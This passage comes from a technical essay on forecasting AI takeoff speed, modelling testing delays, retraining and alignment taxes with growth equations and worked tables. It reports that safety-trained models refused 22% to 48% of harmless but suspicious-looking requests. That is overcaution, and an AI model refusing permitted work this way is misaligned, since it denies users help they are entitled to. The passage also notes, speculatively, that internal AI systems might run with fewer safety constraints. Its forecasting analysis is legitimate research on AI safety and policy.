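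Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same limit by studying whether a small gain in capability grows or fades over successive development cycles. The answer depends on the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder. If both are constant and capability is measured as the logarithm of S, his equation is identical to the lagged growth equation and his ratio is r. He finds that more research effort makes a small gain grow faster, but only up to a rate of ln r / L. In the running example, the gain therefore takes at least 3.8 lags to double, or 1.9 years with a six-month lag.

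In Burtsev's model, a testing delay leaves r unchanged, but a test that keeps some improvements out of later systems weakens the feedback and lowers r. If testing reduced the feedback in the running example by 20%, λ would fall from 0.6 to 0.48 and r from 1.2 to 0.96, so progress would slow over time instead of speeding up. A forecaster who expects tests to block some improvements permanently should change λ as well as L.

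### When the lag shrinks or some improvements skip it

The result holds if the lag stays above some minimum. Ord shows that a shrinking lag can allow an explosion, but only if it shrinks fast enough. If successive loops take one month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two months. If they take one month, half a month, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no explosion. Ord thinks loop times will probably reach a minimum, because the most important loops include steps such as training.

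Whether to model testing as a fixed delay depends on what sets the length of the test. A legal minimum of 30 days is a fixed delay. A test that runs until an AI evaluator has finished might get shorter as AI improves, in which case treating it as fixed would make the late stages of the forecast too slow. A compromise is to shorten the test in proportion to the speedup in research, down to a minimum such as the time people need to read the results and decide.

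Li and colleagues also warn that their proof does not cover systems with an additional channel of instant feedback. Developers can change the prompts, tools and software around a model in hours, and a rule about new models might not cover such changes. To represent them in the lagged equation, a forecaster can split λ into a part that acts at once, λ_now, and a part that waits. The current S then has the exponent λ_now − β, and an explosion is possible only if λ_now exceeds β. In the running example, where β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, more than five-sixths of the feedback would have to skip testing. Ord doubts that such changes could cause an explosion on their own, since he expects improvements to the software around a fixed model to run out quickly.

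### Retraining as a recurring wait

Training a new model from scratch also adds a delay to the loop, and forecasters have studied this delay more closely than the one from testing. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates the effect in two ways and gets very different answers.

The first estimate assumes that training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. Developers can use a doubling in training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. With Davidson's median parameters, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time takes one more doubling, which brings the total to six and makes the acceleration take about 20% longer. The running example needs ten doublings to double its pace, so by the same reasoning it would need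 eleven.

The other estimate assumes that AI takes over research while training runs are still long. In a spreadsheet model with an initial run of 100 days, progress takes about 16 months to reach infinity, compared with 5 months without retraining. With an initial run of 30 days, it takes 10 months. Some of the extra time comes from diverting half the compute from research to training in the version with retraining, rather than from waiting. Davidson calls the whole note rough and says he is less confident in its methods than usual.

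In the running example, a fixed three-month lag multiplies the duration by about 2.4, between the twofold and threefold slowdowns in Davidson's spreadsheets. In Davidson's model, however, retraining gets faster as software improves, which is why the model can still reach infinity. More efficient training would not shorten a fixed testing period, such as 30 days of observation.

### What is known about real lags

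Evidence on recent models shows the order of events more clearly than the time between them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) reports that Anthropic appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them, and that OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5. At least part of the time between completing these models and releasing them therefore did not delay research. Setting L to the full interval from the end of training to public release would overstate the delay.

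The interval between finishing a model and first using it internally matters more. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says it is unclear whether companies assess models before internal use as they do before release. It also suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that internal systems could run with fewer safety constraints. If companies do little testing before internal use, testing could currently delay research use by close to zero, and a rule requiring tests would add nearly their full length.

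Other published figures cover more than testing. In March 2025, Davidson put training runs at about three months and the gap between leading models at one to two years. That gap is mostly research and preparation, so it is not a lag. Burtsev uses six months for the whole delay between a capability gain and its effect on research, a value he chose as plausible rather than measured. His competition scenarios range from 0.3 years for closed laboratories with fast internal cycles to 1 year for rival blocs that are slow to adopt each other's advances.

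| Interval | Length | Where it belongs | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use to public release | Above zero for three recent models | After research use | 10.8 months, unchanged |
| Finished model to internal use | Unclear, possibly near zero | Inside the loop if every model has to wait | 17.0 months if it is one month |
| Training run | About 3 months in 2025 | Inside the loop | 25.6 months if it never shortens |
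| Capability gain to its effect on research | 6 months, assumed by Burtsev | Inside the loop | 35.6 months |

These rows overlap, so adding them together would count some time twice. Burtsev's six months already include training and testing, so a forecaster who uses that figure should add time for a testing rule only if the rule requires more than current practice.

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report how long their development loops take, particularly the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. A forecast that includes testing time would also need the dates on which each model finished training, entered internal research use and reached the public. Until companies publish those dates, a range for L of one week to three months represents the uncertainty better than a single value, even though the running example's result then ranges from 12.5 to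 25.6 months.

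## Adding an alignment tax on research

An alignment tax lengthens a forecast by a percentage rather than a fixed amount of time. According to Wiktionary, the term first appears in an August 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had thought of the cost as time. The Effective Altruism Forum lists Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* under *alignment tax*.

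The LessWrong entry on the *alignment tax* describes two extremes. If aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If aligning it eliminates all of its performance, alignment is impossible in practice. Christiano saw two responses to the cases in between. Companies and governments can be willing to accept the loss, or researchers can reduce it. A forecast that includes a tax has to make an assumption about both.

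### Where each kind of tax enters the growth law

Around the end of 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, distinguished three kinds of cost in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is how much worse the aligned model performs than the unaligned one. A *development tax* is the staff time, compute and human feedback spent on aligning the model. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to align a newly trained model well enough to use. Leike wrote that this took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and that the company could by then do it in three. Those months are a fixed delay and belong in the lag L of the previous section if developers can't use the model in the meantime.

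The development tax has to be split again, because labour and compute affect research differently. Let W be the AI workforce and E the compute for experiments. The growth law is then

g = g0 × W^λ × E^μ × S^(−β)

where the exponent μ (mu) measures how much extra experiments speed up progress. The running example keeps E at 1 and lets W grow in step with S.

If a fifth of the AI researchers work on safety, W falls to 0.8 × S and E stays the same. If safety work takes a fifth of the computers, W and E both fall, because the same machines run the researchers and their experiments. Training runs also shrink.

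A performance tax also enters through W, because a less capable researcher gets less done with the same compute. Leike suggests measuring this tax by the extra compute the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax on his measure is 100%, which halves the workforce. In general, a tax of x on this measure reduces research input by a share x / (1 + x), so a forecaster has to check which of the two numbers a source gives.

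None of the three taxes changes S^(−β), because the difficulty of the next idea depends on what researchers have already found. If the forecast ends when the aligned model reaches a given level, a performance tax also raises the software level needed to get there. In the running example, a 100% tax would raise it from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000. At the taxed pace, that last doubling adds only about eleven days.

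A performance tax has no effect on capability takeoff if developers apply the safety training only to the version they sell and use a version without it for their research.

### The cost of a constant tax

Suppose developers give up a constant share τ (tau) of research input from the start of takeoff to the end. R is then (1 − τ) × S, and the growth law becomes

g = g0 × (1 − τ)^λ × S^φ

The tax multiplies the pace by the same factor at every level of S, which amounts to a lower g0. Takeoff duration is inversely proportional to g0, so

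T with the tax = T without it × (1 − τ)^(−λ)

A 20% tax multiplies the duration by 0.8^(−0.6), or 1.14, which adds about 1.5 months to the running example. A 50% tax multiplies it by 1.52 and adds about 5.6 months. Because λ is below 1, losing half the researchers slows progress by only about a third.

The share τ should cover only what developers spend beyond the safety work already in the baseline, for the reasons given earlier.

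The size of the effect depends heavily on λ. With Forethought's median of 0.3, a 20% tax lengthens takeoff by 7%. With the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, it lengthens takeoff by 37%. Two forecasters who agree on r and on the untaxed duration can therefore differ fivefold on how much the same safety programme would delay takeoff.

A constant tax can't turn an accelerating takeoff into a decelerating one, because it doesn't change φ or r. In the running example, each doubling is still 7% shorter than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at 16.5 months instead of 14.4. A 90% tax stretches the takeoff to 43 months, but the formula still reaches infinity, whereas a fixed lag of even one day prevents that.

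The formula also assumes that λ stays the same however many AI researchers there are. If research needs experiments as well as ideas, adding or diverting labour eventually has very little effect. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this using an estimate of how easily labour replaces capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were like manufacturing in this respect, unlimited labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold.

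If labour and experiment compute count equally today and AI then multiplies labour by 100, the manufacturing estimate implies that moving 20% of researchers to safety would lower research input by about 3%. Moving 20% of experiment compute would lower it by about 18%. A company could then assign a large AI workforce to safety with almost no loss of speed, provided the safety researchers ran few experiments. Forethought knows of no good estimate for AI research itself, so a forecaster should treat λ = 0.6 as the more cautious assumption about how much diverting labour slows research.

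### Taxes on compute

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (July 2026) estimates that ten times less research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The estimate assumes that the company cuts its experiments, its AI researchers and its training runs by the same factor. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

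A tax of 20% or 50% is a much smaller cut than 90%, so the estimate has to be scaled down. The simplest way is to assume a *power law*, in which cutting compute by a factor of c always slows takeoff by c raised to a fixed exponent. The estimated sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut gives an exponent of 0.78, since 10^0.78 is about 6. A 20% tax then makes takeoff last 0.8^(−0.78), or 1.19, times as long, and a 50% tax about 1.7 times as long.

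The power law is more than a convenient curve. Suppose that capability K is a running total of training compute, with each unit weighted by the quality of the software at the time developers spend it. If a company spends C per month on training, K grows at the rate C × S / K. Now compare a company that has all its compute with one that has c times less, at the moment when each reaches the same K, and call the slowdown N. The growth formula gives

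N = c × (S of the full company / S of the cut company)

so the cut company needs c/N times better software to reach the same capability. With a tenfold cut and a sixfold slowdown, its software has to be about 1.7 times better.

Better software also means that the cut company has already used up more of the easy ideas. If research depends mainly on experiment compute, its software improves more slowly by a factor of c^μ for the missing compute, and by a further (c/N)^β for the harder ideas. Once software and capability are growing at the same rate, that slowdown is also N, so

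N = c^μ × (c/N)^β, which gives N = c^((μ + β) / (1 + β))

The exponent is the same for any size of cut, so the slowdown follows a power law. For example, μ = 0.6 and β = 0.8 give an exponent of 0.78. If ideas get harder to find very quickly (a large β), the exponent approaches 1 and a tenfold cut slows takeoff almost tenfold. If they hardly get harder to find (a small β), the slowdown comes almost entirely from the direct loss of research effort.

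The derivation assumes that μ is constant over the whole range of cuts. It also treats AI progress as one continuous training run, which leaves out capabilities that require a company to restart training from scratch. Restarting would take longer with less compute, so the real slowdown would be larger than the derived one.

| Share of input given up | Labour only (exponent 0.6), months | All research compute (exponent 0.78), months | Range for compute, months |
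|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 10.8 | |
| 10% | 11.5 | 11.7 | 11.4 to 11.9 |
| 20% | 12.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 to 13.2 |
| 50% | 16.4 | 18.5 | 15.8 to 20.2 |
| 90% | 43.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 to 86.4 |

(The table applies each multiplier to the running example. The range for compute uses the ends of the AI Futures Project's interval.)

For taxes up to about 20%, the choice between the two exponents changes the forecast by half a month or less, so a forecaster who can't tell whether safety work will take labour or compute can use either with little error. At 50%, the difference is about two months.

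*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower compute growth would affect METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, algorithms improve only through experiments and AI labour has no effect, which rules out a software-only explosion. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so halving one halves the other. If human researchers also contribute, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

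As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Algorithms stay roughly the same within each family. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The paper then applies the result to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

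A constant alignment tax delays milestones without slowing growth. A company that always gives 20% of its compute to safety has 20% less for capabilities every year, but the remaining 80% grows as fast as the total. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the company makes up a 20% loss in a little over two months and a 50% loss in seven. Every later milestone arrives late by that amount. If the tax began well before takeoff, it delays the start and end of takeoff equally, so the duration stays the same.

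To halve the growth of compute for capabilities, the tax would have to keep rising, to about 45% after one year and 70% after two.

Which estimate to use therefore depends on what drives progress in the baseline. The AI Futures Project's exponent suits a forecast like the running example, in which compute is constant and progress comes from software. Whitfill and colleagues' rule suits earlier years, when growing compute drives most of the progress. They limit it to the period before any software-only explosion begins.

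### A tax that depends on capability

A *safety tax function* can represent alignment either as a problem that researchers might solve or as a permanent burden on developers. It gives the total safety investment needed at each level of capability to keep a technology's risk acceptable. Safety and capability are in the same units, such as dollars or researcher-months, so that their ratio is meaningful.

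Some problems stay solved, so their safety tax function rises until someone finds the solution and then goes flat. For example, error-correcting codes let engineers send data over noisy lines however much traffic there is. Computer security, by contrast, needs ever more investment because new systems bring new weaknesses. Most real problems mix the two patterns. Error-correcting codes always reduce efficiency slightly, and many individual security flaws can be fixed completely.

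The tax is likely to peak at intermediate stages of AI development. Weak systems need little safety work, and once the technology is mature, developers only have to keep applying known precautions. In between, they have to apply precautions and also do the research to invent them. A lower risk tolerance raises the tax at every stage, by an amount that depends on how well people understand the danger.

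The growth law needs the share of input that goes to safety now, whereas a safety tax function gives running totals. To convert, let K be the total investment in capability so far and Z(K) the total investment in safety that it requires. If Z rises by z for each extra unit of K, the current share is

τ = z / (1 + z)

If safety always needs a quarter as much research as capability, z is 0.25 and τ is 20% throughout, which is the constant tax above. Once a solution exists and Z goes flat, z and τ are both zero. If Z rises almost vertically, for example because a sudden jump in capability brings new dangers, τ approaches 100%, which is effectively a pause.

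Suppose that alignment takes half of all research input in the running example until software has improved a thousandfold, and that AI researchers then solve it. The tax applies only to the first 7.2 months of the baseline and adds 3.7 months. Without a solution, it would add 5.6. If the solution leaves a running cost of 2%, that adds about a day. (A tax that rises smoothly has to be added up step by step, which the next section does.)

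Leike draws a similar distinction between alignment work that developers must repeat for each generation of models and a single discovery that works for all of them. He calculates that if the repeated work would take 1% of a new model's development cost, but the AI systems trusted to do it need eleven times the compute because of their own performance tax, the work takes 11%. In the running example, a 1% share adds two days and an 11% share adds about three and a half weeks. A huge tax on a small amount of work can therefore be affordable, but Leike warns that it stops being so if each generation has a higher performance tax than the last, because the costs then compound.

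Developers can also reserve expensive safeguards for the most dangerous tasks. If 1% of the research tasks cost ten times as much and the rest cost the same as before, the average cost goes up by 9%.

### Measured shares of staff and compute

There are few public figures for how much companies spend on safety. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. For Anthropic, it couldn't separate staff costs from the rest. The share of a company's publications that concern safety is a poor substitute, since it can fall when the company publishes more about its products, even if the company does no less safety research.

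Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost about 5% to 20% as much to develop in total as GPT-3 did. As a constant tax, that would add 0.3 to 1.2 months to the running example. He also points out that most of the cost didn't depend on the size of the model, so the same work on a model ten times as expensive would add between 0.5% and 2% to its development cost. In practice, companies spend more on aligning their larger models because more is at stake.

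Safety training can use very little compute. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips to train a 32-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but the model was less capable afterwards.

### Measured effects of safety training on performance

Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and graduate-level science, but gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. They then trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals, in two versions. When each example had a short, fixed line of thought before the refusal, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the test average fell to 32.5%, lower than before the model was trained to reason. When the examples contained long chains of reasoning, the test average fell only to 56.3%, but the model still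 gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against assuming that the loss is inevitable, because the studies measure different things under different conditions.

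Later results favour the more cautious reading. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several methods that reduce the loss of reasoning ability, such as building better safety examples or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues reported in *SAVeR²* that their safety training barely lowered scores on reasoning tests. Their method trains the model on safety and reasoning together. At each step it checks whether the safety update would also worsen reasoning and, if so, removes the part of the update that works against it.

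The average score on five tests rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for a model with 14 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for one with 7 billion, and rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for one with 1.5 billion. An older method lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score by nine points, to 64.4%. For the largest model, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report only one general test, of broad knowledge, where its score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

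They also report that safety training increased refusals of harmless requests, which the five tests don't measure. Before safety training, the comparison model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that merely looked suspicious. Afterwards it refused 22.3%, even though they had trained it specifically to answer such requests. Without that extra training, it refused 47.7%. A refusal can hurt a user far more than a slightly worse answer, but it would slow AI research only if research tasks triggered refusals, which is more likely in fields such as cybersecurity.

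Test scores don't translate directly into τ. The largest model's score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, which is 1.5% fewer correct answers but 10% more errors. If research output is proportional to correct answers, the loss adds about three days to the running example. If researchers spend most of their time finding and repairing mistakes, and 10% more errors means 10% more work, the loss adds nearly three weeks. The table uses correct answers throughout, so it probably understates the larger losses.

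| Model and safety training | Score before | Score after | Change in correct answers | Effect on the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, short refusals (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4 | 32.5 | −49% | +5.3 months |
| 32 billion, reasoned refusals (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4 | 56.3 | −11% | +0.8 months |
| 14 billion, older method (Sun and colleagues) | 73.4 | 64.4 | −12% | +0.9 months |
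| 14 billion, new method (Sun and colleagues) | 73.4 | 73.8 | +0.7% | about a day less |
| 671 billion, new method (Sun and colleagues) | 86.6 | 85.3 | −1.5% | +0.1 months |

These academic experiments used openly available models and far less safety training than a leading company would do. None of the tests measures research ability. Leike's measure would suit a forecast better, because the extra compute an aligned model needs to finish the same research task as an unaligned one can be entered directly into the growth law.

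### When the tax is negative

Safety work can also make a model more useful. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, and that customers strongly preferred models trained to follow instructions. In OpenAI's own comparison, people on average preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The original model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which made much of its ability hard to use.

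In the growth law, a productivity gain is a negative τ. If safety work makes AI researchers 20% more productive, the multiplier is 1.2^(−0.6), or 0.90, and takeoff in the running example is about 1.1 months shorter. Because of diminishing returns, a 20% gain shortens takeoff by less than a 20% loss lengthens it. Work on reliability is the most likely source of such gains, since a researcher who has to check everything an AI produces can't delegate much to it. If the net effect is a gain, a forecaster who counts only the slowdown from safety work would get the direction of the change wrong.

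A net tax can hide both the research labor lost to safety work and the productivity gained from it. If a company moves 10% of its AI researchers to safety and their work makes the rest 15% more productive, research input is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035, and takeoff speeds up slightly. Sun and colleagues' definition would miss this speedup because it sets the tax to zero for any improvement.

Gains of this kind may already be in the baseline, so only an improvement beyond current practice justifies a negative τ.

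## When a proportional cost adds more time than a fixed delay

A three-month delay adds three months to a takeoff whether it is slow or fast, while an alignment tax adds a percentage of the takeoff's length. A forecaster who can model only one of them carefully needs to know which will change the result more. Taxes plausibly matter more when research feedback is strong, because a tax slows every round of the feedback loop and the lost time should compound, whereas a delay happens only once.

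A constant tax adds fewer months when feedback is stronger, not more, because takeoff is shorter and the tax adds a percentage of its length. In the running example, a 20% tax adds 1.5 months and a three-month stop in research adds three. If β is 0.75 instead of 0.5, r falls to 0.8 and the baseline rises to about 5.6 years, so the same tax adds about 9.6 months, while the stop still adds three.

A taxed developer takes 14% longer to reach each level of software efficiency, but it then has the same software an untaxed developer had at that level. The earlier delay therefore doesn't slow the next step any further, and the compounding argument is wrong because it counts the same losses twice.

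The damage looks larger if the forecaster compares software levels on a fixed date instead of the time taken to reach a fixed level. When the untaxed developer reaches 1,000,000, a developer with a 20% tax is behind by a factor of about 2 if r is 0.8 and 24 if r is 1.2. But the gap after a three-month stop grows even faster over the same range, from a factor of 1.3 to more than 400, so stronger feedback favours the tax over the stop on either measure.

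### The break-even tax

The *break-even tax* is the constant tax that lengthens takeoff by as much as a given delay. If the delay is D and the baseline duration is T, the two are equal when T × (1 − τ)^(−λ) = T + D, so

τ = 1 − (1 + D/T)^(−1/λ)

For a three-month stop in the running example, D/T is 0.28 and the break-even tax is 34%. A developer would have to give up about a third of its AI researchers throughout takeoff to lose as much time as it would from that one stop.

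| Exponents and starting pace | r | Baseline (months) | Tax equal to one three-month stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.75, first doubling in a month | 0.8 | 66.8 | 7% |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.6, first doubling in a month | 1.0 | 19.9 | 21% |
| Running example | 1.2 | 10.8 | 34% |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, first doubling in a month | 1.5 | 6.8 | 46% |
| Forethought's medians, first doubling in 11 days | 1.2 | 5.4 | 77% |
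| Chan and colleagues' exponents and starting pace | 1.4 | 16.6 | 11% |

(Every row covers a millionfold gain in software efficiency. The first doubling times are rates at the start of takeoff.)

The last two rows show that r alone doesn't determine whether a tax or a fixed delay adds more time. Chan and colleagues have the stronger feedback but the lower break-even tax, because they start from a slower pace and because a high λ means that losing researchers slows progress more. A faster start shortens the whole takeoff in proportion, so a constant tax adds fewer months, while a fixed wait adds the same number.

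With λ at 0.6, a 20% tax and a three-month stop add the same delay when the baseline lasts about 21 months. In a published forecast, the tax therefore adds more time than the stop if the baseline is longer than that, such as three years, and less if it is shorter, such as one year.

A ceiling on software can lengthen a takeoff enough that a proportional tax adds more time than a fixed stop. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* lowers r by a constant amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose that r in the running example falls from 1.2 to zero over forty doublings. Stepping through the first twenty doublings one at a time, as the paper's pseudocode does, gives a takeoff of about 21 months instead of 11. A 20% tax then adds about three months, as much as the stop. Although the ceiling is a trillionfold gain away, the later doublings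 are slow enough for the tax to add this much time.

If software improvement has no ceiling, the delay a constant tax can add is limited when r is above 1. The running example's formula reaches infinity at 14.4 months, so wherever the forecaster puts the end of takeoff, a 20% tax adds at most 2.1 months, and any constant tax below about 27% adds less time than a single three-month stop. There is no such limit when r is 1 or less. Each doubling then takes at least as long as the last, so after enough doublings even a small tax adds more time than any single fixed delay.

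In Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky estimates that a careful project needs at least 50% longer than one that cuts every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. The two are equal for a four-year project. He was comparing whole development projects, not takeoffs, but applying his rule to the running example would add 5.4 months, equivalent to a 49% tax. With r at 0.8, the baseline is longer than four years, so the rule would add two years.

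Some of the costs behind Yudkowsky's 50% tax would not shrink with a faster takeoff. For example, he expects people to review the AI's major decisions and says these reviews limit the pace. A person who needs a day to review a decision still needs a day when software is doubling every week. Yudkowsky drew his percentage from ordinary engineering, such as rockets and secure operating systems, where reviewers and engineers work at similar speeds. A forecaster who uses it should model the human reviews as fixed delays instead of as part of the tax.

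### Waits that cost less than their length

A proportional cost adds more time than a fixed delay when the delay barely slows research. A wait before public release, for example, adds no time to capability takeoff, so any tax on research adds more.

If research continues on the previous model during a three-month test, the test delays the end of the running example by only 1.1 months, so the break-even tax drops from 34% to 15%. The delay hardly depends on feedback, staying between 1.0 and 1.1 months for every r from 0.8 to 1.5.

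So the comparison can depend on a single clause in a testing rule. A three-month test adds about twice as much time as a 20% alignment tax if the rule stops research, but less time than the tax if the rule only keeps the new model out of use.

### A tax that rises with capability

A tax changes the research feedback only if it changes as software improves. Suppose the share of research input left for capability work is S^(−θ), where θ (theta) sets how quickly safety work crowds out the rest. Research input is then S × S^(−θ), or S^(1−θ), and the growth law becomes

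g = g0 × S^(λ(1−θ) − β)

The research feedback is now λ(1 − θ)/β, which is r(1 − θ). Progress stops accelerating when θ reaches 1 − 1/r.

Cunningham and colleagues give a general reason why the two taxes differ. They describe each link in the loop by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input changes by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. Under a constant tax, 1% better software still means 1% more research input, because the tax takes the same fifth before and after the improvement. Under the rising tax, it means only (1 − θ)% more, which weakens the loop. Burtsev similarly finds that raising research productivity by a constant factor speeds up progress but doesn't change whether progress feeds on itself.

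| | Constant 20% tax | θ = 0.1 | θ = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax after a tenfold gain | 20% | 21% | 32% |
| Tax after a thousandfold gain | 20% | 50% | 68% |
| Tax after a millionfold gain | 20% | 75% | 90% |
| Research feedback | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Takeoff duration (months) | 12.4 | 15.3 | 19.9 |

With θ at 0.1, the rising tax adds 4.5 months to the running example, more than a three-month stop would. About two-thirds of the added time comes during the second thousandfold gain. With θ at one-sixth, the acceleration disappears and takeoff lasts as long as it would with r equal to 1. A single wait of any length can't remove the acceleration, because research resumes with the same exponents as before.

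In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike warns about costs that compound from one model generation to the next, and θ can be read as the rate of that compounding. If each tenfold gain in software is a generation, θ = 0.1 means that every generation loses another 21% of the remaining research input. Leike measures the tax as the ratio of the compute an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one to the compute the unaligned model uses, and this ratio would be multiplied by 1.26 each generation. A forecaster could estimate θ by measuring the ratio in two successive generations.

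Leike also considers the opposite pattern, in which each new generation needs a fixed amount of alignment work, so the tax shrinks as research input grows. If alignment takes a fifth of research input at the start of the running example and that amount stays constant, it adds only about five days, because there are soon so many AI researchers that the original fifth is negligible.

A rising tax adds more time than a fixed delay only if the rise lasts long enough. If θ is 0.1 until software has improved a thousandfold, and researchers then solve the problem that caused the tax, the tax adds 1.5 months instead of the 4.5 it would add if it lasted. That is half as long as a three-month stop, and r returns to 1.2 afterwards.

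Even with a tax that rises throughout, the original claim holds only in part. With θ at 0.1, the tax adds 11 months when r is 1.0 but only 2 when r is 1.5. To remove the acceleration at r = 1.5, θ would have to be one-third, which leaves 1% of research input for capabilities by the end. A forecaster should probably describe that as a pause, because capabilities research has nearly stopped. The rising tax has its most distinctive effect when r is only slightly above 1, where a modest rise can turn an accelerating takeoff into a steady one.

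This would be hard to detect from outside. Burtsev points out that progress can become self-amplifying before the acceleration is visible, and can be fast without being self-amplifying. A developer with r at 0.95 and a quick start could therefore look much like one with r at 1.05 for several doublings. Forecasters need measurements of the safety share at different capability levels, since they can't infer θ from the speed of progress alone.

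### Where recurring delays fall

A delay that recurs with each model has some features of a tax. The rule used earlier, a one-month stop at each tenfold gain, adds six months to the running example, as would a constant 52% tax. But the stop's effect on the pace of progress grows over time, from the equivalent of a 38% tax at the first tenfold gain to a 70% tax at the last.

With r at 0.8, the rule still adds six months, but each tenfold gain takes longer than the one before, so the equivalent tax falls from 31% at the first gain to 7% at the last. Recurring stops of fixed length therefore act like a tax that rises in an accelerating takeoff and falls in a decelerating one.

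The stops must keep their length for this to work. In Forethought's spreadsheets on retraining, training runs become shorter as software improves, and the delay acts more like a constant tax. When software had to double 4.3 times before the pace of progress doubled, Forethought found that retraining lengthened the time to infinity from 8 months to 27. In the fastest case, where software had to double only 1.5 times, retraining lengthened it from 1.3 months to 4.6. Takeoff lasts roughly three and a half times as long in both cases, but retraining adds 19 months in one and about 3 in the other. (The fastest case also starts with a shorter doubling time, so feedback isn't the only difference.)

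Leike's priorities for AI systems that do alignment research fit this result. He thinks such systems could tolerate a performance tax of 10x or even 100x, since they don't have to compete for customers. He still wants to shorten the calendar time between training a model and using it, because alignment research has to keep up with capabilities. He is writing about safety, not forecasting, but he also treats time as the scarcer resource when progress is fast.

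### When research input grows from outside

The results so far assume that compute is constant and that better software is the only source of extra research input. Economists usually assume instead that the number of researchers grows for outside reasons, such as population growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses the same growth law with research input growing at a constant rate n. In the long run, the stock of ideas grows at a rate of λn/β, which doesn't depend on the share of people who do research.

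A change in the share has a *level effect*: it makes the stock of ideas permanently larger or smaller than it would have been, but growth returns to its old rate. A *growth effect* would change the long-run rate itself. Applied to AI, a constant alignment tax has only a level effect, which is why it makes every later milestone late by the same amount when compute is growing. That lag settles at

lag = ln(1/(1 − τ)) / n

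The lag doesn't depend on λ or β, so forecasters who disagree about research feedback should still agree on it. If research input doubles every year, a 20% tax eventually causes a lag of 3.9 months, and a 50% tax a lag of one year.

The lag builds up gradually. With λ at 0.6, the 20% tax causes a lag of 1.3 months after one year and 2.7 months after three. For this reason, Jones warns against dismissing level effects. He estimates that population growth, the only source of long-run growth in his model, accounts for 20% of American growth per person since 1950. Most of the rest came from changes that can't continue forever, including a rising share of people in research. A forecast that covers two or three years should simulate the path instead of adding the full lag at once.

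Jones's reasoning also explains when a tax could have a growth effect. The share of people doing research can't rise above 100%, so increases in it can't add to growth indefinitely, but the share left after safety work can in principle keep halving. If that share shrinks at a rate h, long-run growth falls to λ(n − h)/β for as long as the shrinking continues. This is the outside-growth version of the rising tax.

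Most forecasts combine the two sources, with AI doing the research while compute also grows. If r is below 1, the lag formula still gives the eventual delay from a constant tax. In the slow case above, r is 0.8 and the baseline is 5.6 years. If compute doubles every year, the baseline shrinks to 2.9 years and a 20% tax adds less than three months instead of 9.6 months. Growing compute also helps a developer catch up after a wait, so neither figure from the constant-compute case carries over unchanged.

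### Choosing which cost to model first

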